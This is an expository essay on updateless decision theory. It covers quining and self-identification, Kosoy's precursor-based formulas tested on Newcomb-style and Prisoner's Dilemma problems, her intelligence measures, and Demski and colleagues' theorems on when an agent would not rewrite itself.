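Even a perfect method for finding a given program in the world won't help an agent that doesn't know its own program. People seem to be in this position, and *Identity and quining in UDT* raises the question of what decision theory they should use.

Readers of Dai's 2009 proposal had already found a related puzzle about agents that do have their code. If quining supplies an agent with the text S, how can the agent tell that S is its own code? One participant proposed a test in which the agent should answer "yes" if S is correct, and "no" if someone has replaced S with another text and left the rest of the agent unchanged. An agent that also had its code from a second source could compare the two, but it would then have to trust that source. The participant concluded that the test seems impossible to pass without an outside device that reads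 the agent's code back to it.

In the same discussion, someone suggested that quining might be only a stopgap, and that a person could instead consider what follows if everyone with the same experiences and memories makes the same choice. The objection was that two people might share all their experiences while one has a hidden flaw that makes that person defect. Under a revised proposal, a person would consider whether the other person would think of the reasoning behind the choice and find it convincing. But reasoning that depends on whether someone else would follow the same reasoning needs a description of itself, so the original problem returns in a smaller form.

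Vladimir Nesov's general advice to look for dependence is hard to follow here, but a rough self-image may be enough in ordinary life. A person can pick themselves out of a description of a room without knowing how their brain works. A rough self-image becomes unreliable only when the world contains many near copies of the person, and that is when an exact specification would matter.

### Kosoy's return to quining

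*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), a later work by Kosoy and Appel, presents a theory that addresses which computations a world runs. Its agents have hypotheses about both physical states and the results of computations. "Infra-Bayesian" means that an agent can use a set of probability distributions where an ordinary agent would use one, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out under a given hypothesis.

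In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the agent has a bird's-eye description of the universe and searches it for places where its own source code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere in some possible universe, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. The theory thus offers a rule for what MacAskill saw as only a choice of interpretation. But the agent again identifies itself by its source code, a practice Kosoy had criticized in 2015.

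Kosoy took up this tension in a comment written after the theory appeared, so no earlier than late 2021. Her first point was that quines are not unique. Many different programs can follow the same theory while each refers to its own text, so the theory may recommend different actions to different programs. She thought this might resolve both the anti-Newcomb problem and Dai's three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which UDT also does worse than CDT. The UDT program that Omega simulates does worse than a CDT agent, but a UDT program built on a different quine might do as well.

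This is similar to how Bob avoids the problem built around Alice, and it has the same limits. The second program has to recognize that its choice doesn't determine what the simulated program does, and Omega can always simulate the second program instead.

Her second point concerned agents that don't know their source code, which she said arguably include humans. She no longer considered this an issue. A person using the theory as advice follows a procedure that obtains its own code by quining, so the person doesn't need to know their own code. In effect, the person runs an infra-Bayesian agent inside themselves and gives it their own prior beliefs and utility function. The theory can also be used to measure from outside how intelligently an agent pursues a goal. The measuring procedure then needs the agent's code, but the agent doesn't need to know it.

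The first half of this answer also helps with the puzzle about checking one's code. A person following a written procedure can act as the outside reader by comparing the procedure's text with the text it constructs. However, Omega predicts what the person will do, and people can abandon a procedure. The procedure's choice therefore determines the contents of the second box only if the person would reliably follow the procedure to the end.

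## Defining the agent by its origin

*Identity and quining in UDT* represents an agent's builder, the precursor, as a program P so that the agent can use what its builder knows. P takes no input, and its output, P(), is the successor, a program that receives inputs and acts. P can stand for a human programmer or for the agent before its latest rewrite. A UDT agent considers what would follow if its own code returned a certain output, whereas the successor considers what would follow if P had built a program that returned that output.

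The commenter jessicat put the idea more simply as asking which agent a UDT agent would design, then doing what that agent would do. Kosoy thought this was about right.

### Dai's earlier version

Dai had described something similar in 2009, while discussing his own proposal. He wanted a decision algorithm that needed no special rules for awkward cases, and suggested "do what my creator would want me to do". Given an input X, the program returns the entry for X in a hypothetical lookup table. This is the table its creator would have written, with enough time and computing power, to list the best output for every possible input. In counterfactual mugging, the creator writes the table without knowing how Omega's coin will land, so the entry for heads is "pay $100".

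Dai called this Exceptionless Decision Theory, or XDT. (Kosoy uses "XDT" differently, as a placeholder for the correct theory.) Dai's program fills in the table using its creator's decision theory, beliefs and aims. He conjectured that a TDT creator would produce the equivalent of a TDT agent, while a CDT creator would produce an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

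The program can also inherit its creator's mistakes. Suppose that before the creator starts coding, Omega predicts how the program will respond to counterfactual mugging. A CDT creator would regard the prediction as fixed and write "refuse" in the table, and Dai agreed that the program would then refuse. Another participant objected that human creators run on brains, not on a decision theory. Dai proposed approximating the human with some combination of decision theory, beliefs and utility function.

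Kosoy's successor judges each program that P might have built by the logical consequences of P building it, including the consequences for anyone who predicted P. It uses this standard instead of copying P's decision theory, so the successor of a CDT programmer would pay in this example.

### The formulas one by one

Like formula (1), each of Kosoy's other formulas picks the option with the highest E[ U() | condition ]. The formulas differ in which options the agent chooses between and in what it assumes about P when it evaluates each option. As before, *x* is the input the agent has received.

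| Formula | Options | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| (2) | policies *f* | P()(y) = f(y) for all inputs y |
| (3) | policies *f* | P() is a lookup table for *f* |
| (4) | programs π | P() = π |
| (4′) | programs π | P() is a program that idles for a fixed time, then runs π |
| (5) | outputs *o* | P() is some program that begins "on input *x*, return *o* and stop" |
| (6) | outputs *o* | P() is the agent's own code with that line in front |

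An agent using formula (2) needs P's text but not its own, so it doesn't need quining. A problem arises when Omega simulates a formula (2) agent and the player is one too. Omega doesn't run P, so by Kosoy's standard, which Manfred disputed, the player should take both boxes and leave with $1,000. But the player may have enough computing power to suspect that P built a formula (2) agent. If so, when it assumes that P's program takes one box, it will consider it more likely that Omega's simulated agent does too.

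In a simplified calculation, a small suspicion is enough to make the player take one box. Let *q* be the probability the player gives to P having built the kind of agent that Omega simulates, and suppose the player otherwise sees no link between its choice and the second box. Taking one box then adds *q* × $1,000,000 to the expected contents of the second box and costs $1,000, so the player takes one box whenever *q* is above 0.1%.

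Formula (3) removes this link by having the agent imagine that P built a lookup table, a program that stores one answer for each input and does no reasoning. The agent can't infer anything about what a reasoning agent would do from the assumption that such a table takes one box. But if Omega runs whatever P built, the imagined table determines both the prediction and the choice, so the agent still one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

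| Omega simulates | Payoff if P built a one-boxing table | Payoff if P built a two-boxing table | Formula (3) agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the player that P built | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one box |
| a UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both boxes |
| a formula (3) agent, without running P | $0 | $1,000 | both boxes |

The middle row is the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, where the formula (3) agent collects the $1,000 that a UDT agent misses. In the bottom row, the second box is empty because the simulated agent also takes both boxes.

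Lookup tables are far too large to use. A 300-bit input has about 10^90 possible values, and the table needs an entry for each. Formula (1) has the same problem, since its policies also cover every input. Formula (4) replaces tables with programs, which can be short, but the best program might be one that carries out formula (4) itself. That program would then start its own search, and the process might never end.

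Formula (4′) prevents this with a time limit. The successor spends part of its time searching for the best program and the rest running that program on *x*. It produces no output while it searches, so it evaluates each π as if P had built a program that waits equally long before running π.

This is inefficient, because the agent ignores its actual input until the search is over. An agent using formula (5) compares possible outputs only on the input it has received, *x*, and leaves the rest of the imagined program unspecified. That is enough for counterfactual mugging, where Omega's payment on tails depends only on the program's output on heads, but not when the best output on *x* depends on the program's answers to other inputs.

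Demski and colleagues give an example of such a problem, aimed at Dai's first version of UDT. An agent presses a green or a red button. The experimenter erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second try, and has it choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. On the second try, a formula (5) agent can only guess what the rest of its program does on the first try. If it gives probability *g* to green, then pressing green is worth 10*g* dollars and red is worth 5(1 − *g*). It presses red if *g* is below one third, and if it reasons the same way on the first try, it gets $5.

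Formula (6) fills in the rest of the program with the agent's own code, which requires quining again. A footnote in Kosoy's post acknowledges that this leaves out agents that can't access their code. Each instance can now take into account what the same code does on other inputs. Kosoy expected the instances to cooperate through acausal trade, in which agents that have no contact benefit each other because each can reason about how the other decides. Such trade should be easy for instances of one agent because they share a utility function.

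When Nate Soares questioned this step, Kosoy admitted that she hoped for such cooperation but could not prove it would happen. The button problem shows why a proof is needed. If the agent expects its code to press red on the first try, it does better by pressing red on the second, and formula (6) does not rule out that expectation.

### A game with three players

Dai pointed out that the anti-Newcomb problem resembled a puzzle he had posed in 2009. Omega hosts a game for three AIs, two of which it built. Both of these run TDT and cannot modify themselves, but one wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. A human submits the third AI, and Omega's AIs can read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they face.

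| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Player defects | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the human submits a CDT agent, which always defects. Each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to face the CDT agent or the other TDT agent, whose move will match its own. Cooperating earns (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 on average and defecting earns 1, so Omega's AIs cooperate. If Omega picks the CDT agent, it gets 6, while a TDT agent in its place would cooperate and get 5. So even a human who follows TDT should submit the CDT agent.

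Kosoy treats the human as the precursor, P. The submitted program plays in two of the three possible pairs, so its expected payoff is a third of the sum of its payoffs against Omega's two AIs. She argues that both AIs will cooperate whatever P submits, or at least that the successor will find no strong link between their moves and its assumptions about P. If P submits a program that always defects, the expected payoff is (6 + 6)/3 = 4, compared with (5 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.3 for one that always cooperates. The successor therefore defects, as a CDT agent would.

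This argument depends on Omega's AIs cooperating with a program they can see will defect. Yudkowsky had questioned this in 2009, asking what would happen if the AIs defected whenever someone submitted a CDT agent, to give people a reason to submit a TDT agent. Defecting would then earn the submitted program only (1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.7. Carrying out the threat would also lower the average payoff of Omega's AIs from 2.5 to 1, because they don't know whom they face. Yudkowsky regarded the question of who effectively commits first as an open problem, and Kosoy's formulas don't settle it.

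Dai saw the game as a model of a human-built AI meeting an alien AI in space. Each side can build up arms or hold back, with payoffs like those above. If most AIs in the universe cooperate with strangers, humans might gain by building one that defects. But the aliens' designers might reason the same way. Dai concluded that if both AIs used Kosoy's theory, the human AI's move would depend on how correlated it thought the two designers' decisions were, and Kosoy agreed.

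### Do copies still cooperate?

V_V objected that the purpose of quining is to let an agent cooperate with its copies, and that an agent defined by its origin would lose this ability. Kosoy replied that it would keep the ability when the precursors are symmetric. If two precursors run the same program, an assumption about what one built also determines what the other built, so their successors cooperate. A formula (4′) agent can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent by choosing a UDT agent as its π. Her other variants don't seem to allow this, which she counted in favor of (4′).

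She also denied that an agent should cooperate with every copy of itself. If Omega copied the successor after P built it, or ran a copy of P to produce a second successor, P's decision determines what both successors do. But if the other program has the same code by coincidence, P's decision has no effect on it. If that program cooperates, then under the three-player game's payoffs P gets 5 by building another cooperator and 6 by building a defector. A precursor that followed UDT would therefore not build a UDT agent in this case.

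It is hard to say what counts as a coincidence. Two programmers who have never met might write the same program because they read the same papers and found the same arguments convincing. If each decides to exploit the other's cooperator, both build defectors and get 1. Because their decisions are correlated, a good theory should tell them to cooperate. Kosoy's proposal gives a sensible answer when one precursor is a copy of the other or when the two are unrelated. In intermediate cases, the successor has to estimate how closely the two precursors' decisions are linked, which is the problem UDT already had with programs that are similar but not identical.

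### A successor that can compute what P built

Dai's more technical worry was that a successor with more computing power than P could run P and see what it built. A formula (3) agent would discover that P had built a formula (3) agent and not a lookup table, so it would know that its assumption was false for every policy. An ordinary conditional expectation divides by the probability of the condition, which would now be zero. Dai had hoped to solve decision theory without having to make sense of assumptions an agent knows to be false.

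Kosoy compared this with logical counterfactual mugging, in which Omega replaces the coin flip with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. An agent that can calculate the digit should still give weight to the case where its parity is the opposite. She thought any method that achieved this would also handle the precursor.

She suggested calculating the expected values with only as much computing power as P has, since P cannot simulate itself. The successor could use its extra power to compare more options and, under formula (4′), to run the program it chooses. She thought this might also help against a predictor weaker than the successor. If the predictor is at least as powerful as P, the successor could choose a UDT agent symmetric to the predictor as its π.

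This works only if P's output is hard to predict. If a precursor simply prints a stored program, anyone who reads the precursor's text can see what it will output. Kosoy presented the idea as a possible solution that needed more thought.

Soares thought the core problem was reasoning from false premises, and that Kosoy's agents did not address it. Kosoy conceded that her logical expected values were mostly wishful thinking so far, but argued that studying how agents would use them could show what properties they need. Benya Fallenstein encouraged her to specify her models fully so that she could prove what the agents would do, and Kosoy agreed. Her claims about how the formulas behave rest on informal arguments, whereas Fallenstein had proved theorems about modal UDT.

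### A generic precursor

A human programmer can't realistically write a formal model of herself into an AI. Kosoy ends the post by promising a follow-up that would replace the programmer with a generic precursor, defined using a formal description of the AI's hardware and Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The precursor would be an average over all "theories of physics" that contain the AI's hardware, weighted in the same way.

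Kosoy said this led her to the subject. UDT takes in and returns a finite number of bits, while a realistic AI has continuous streams of input and output and must account for its own hardware. A precursor seemed to her the natural way to include the hardware.

She had already worked out a version of the idea in 2014, in a series of posts on measuring intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined a measure that scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, but in their definition the agent stands outside the world. Kosoy wanted to score a program *q* running on a given piece of hardware inside the world. In simplified notation, her measure is:

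> I(q) = E[ U(Y) | Q(X) = q ]

Y is the physical universe, where the agent's actions produce utility. X is an ideal universe in which the hardware never breaks its own rules, and Q(X) is the program that ends up on the hardware there. Both universes are random, with simpler ones more likely. The assumption Q(X) = *q* plays the same role as P() = π in formula (4), and the random process that puts *q* on the hardware acts as the precursor. A program's intelligence is thus the expected utility of the "decision" to create it.

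The separate ideal universe fixes a problem in Kosoy's first version of the measure, where the agent was too certain about its hardware. If the description specified a human brain down to its elementary particles, and the agent then discovered that it was a cruder, molecular-level simulation, it would no longer have grounds for trusting its own reasoning.

A later post in the series addresses another fault, which Kosoy illustrates with a universe of "Snarks" who reward any robot whose code is all zeros and eat every other robot. If simple universes like this get enough weight, the all-zeros program counts as the most intelligent, though it does nothing. Her remedy splits the AI into a "child" machine that only observes and an "adult" machine that acts. The child writes a program, which the operator later loads into the adult. The measure scores the child by assuming only that the adult received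 the program this child would write, so no one can reward the child for its code. Formula (4) doesn't prevent such rewards, because the agent assumes that P built a program with a particular text.

When a reader asked Kosoy to work through the measure for something simple, such as a thermostat, she said this would be very complicated. Solomonoff probabilities are uncomputable, and she wasn't sure that anyone had found the right definition of logical probabilities.

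### When an agent endorses its successors

Demski and colleagues study the relation between precursor and successor more generally. They call one agent the trustor and the other the trustee, and define trust as the trustor not preferring to modify the trustee when it has the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times, two AIs, or a human and an AI in either role. Kosoy changes the decision theory so that the successor does what its precursor would want, whereas Demski and colleagues keep UDT and look for conditions under which a UDT agent has no reason to modify itself.

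The simplest theorem concerns UDT1.1, the version that chooses a complete policy. It assumes that a policy's payoff depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another in which it only pretends to and then acts as the rewritten agent would. The two policies look the same from outside, so they have the same payoff, and rewriting is never strictly better.

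This doesn't contradict Kosoy's claim that a UDT agent would rewrite itself in the anti-Newcomb problem, where a player that turns itself into a two-boxer gets $1,001,000. A player that only pretends to do so must have "take both boxes" in its original policy. If the simulated agent sees the same thing when it chooses a box, it follows that policy too, so the second box is empty and the player gets $1,000. The two players behave alike but earn different amounts, which the theorem's assumption rules out.

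Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying for another reason. A UDT1.1 agent settles all its choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. A realistic agent must do so, so they turn to Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses one output at a time. They prove that this version doesn't prefer to rewrite itself, assuming it faces no traps like the button problem, but they consider that assumption too close to the conclusion.

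A further theorem assumes that the agent knows it will follow UDT but not what it will choose, and that each rewrite can change its response to only one input. The theorem also requires the agent to value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

Their work also points to a risk in Kosoy's suggestion that a successor should reason with its precursor's computing power. An agent that has done little thinking may have almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, even if it uses logical induction. A stronger successor that deferred to those beliefs could throw away much of what it had since worked out.

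Demski and colleagues illustrate a better rule with a counterfactual mugging in which the agent pays $10 on heads to earn $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay. The agent should use what it has learned exactly when Omega's prediction takes that information into account. Demski and colleagues would like to extend this rule to what an agent learns by thinking, but they haven't yet found a way, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something from its own calculations.
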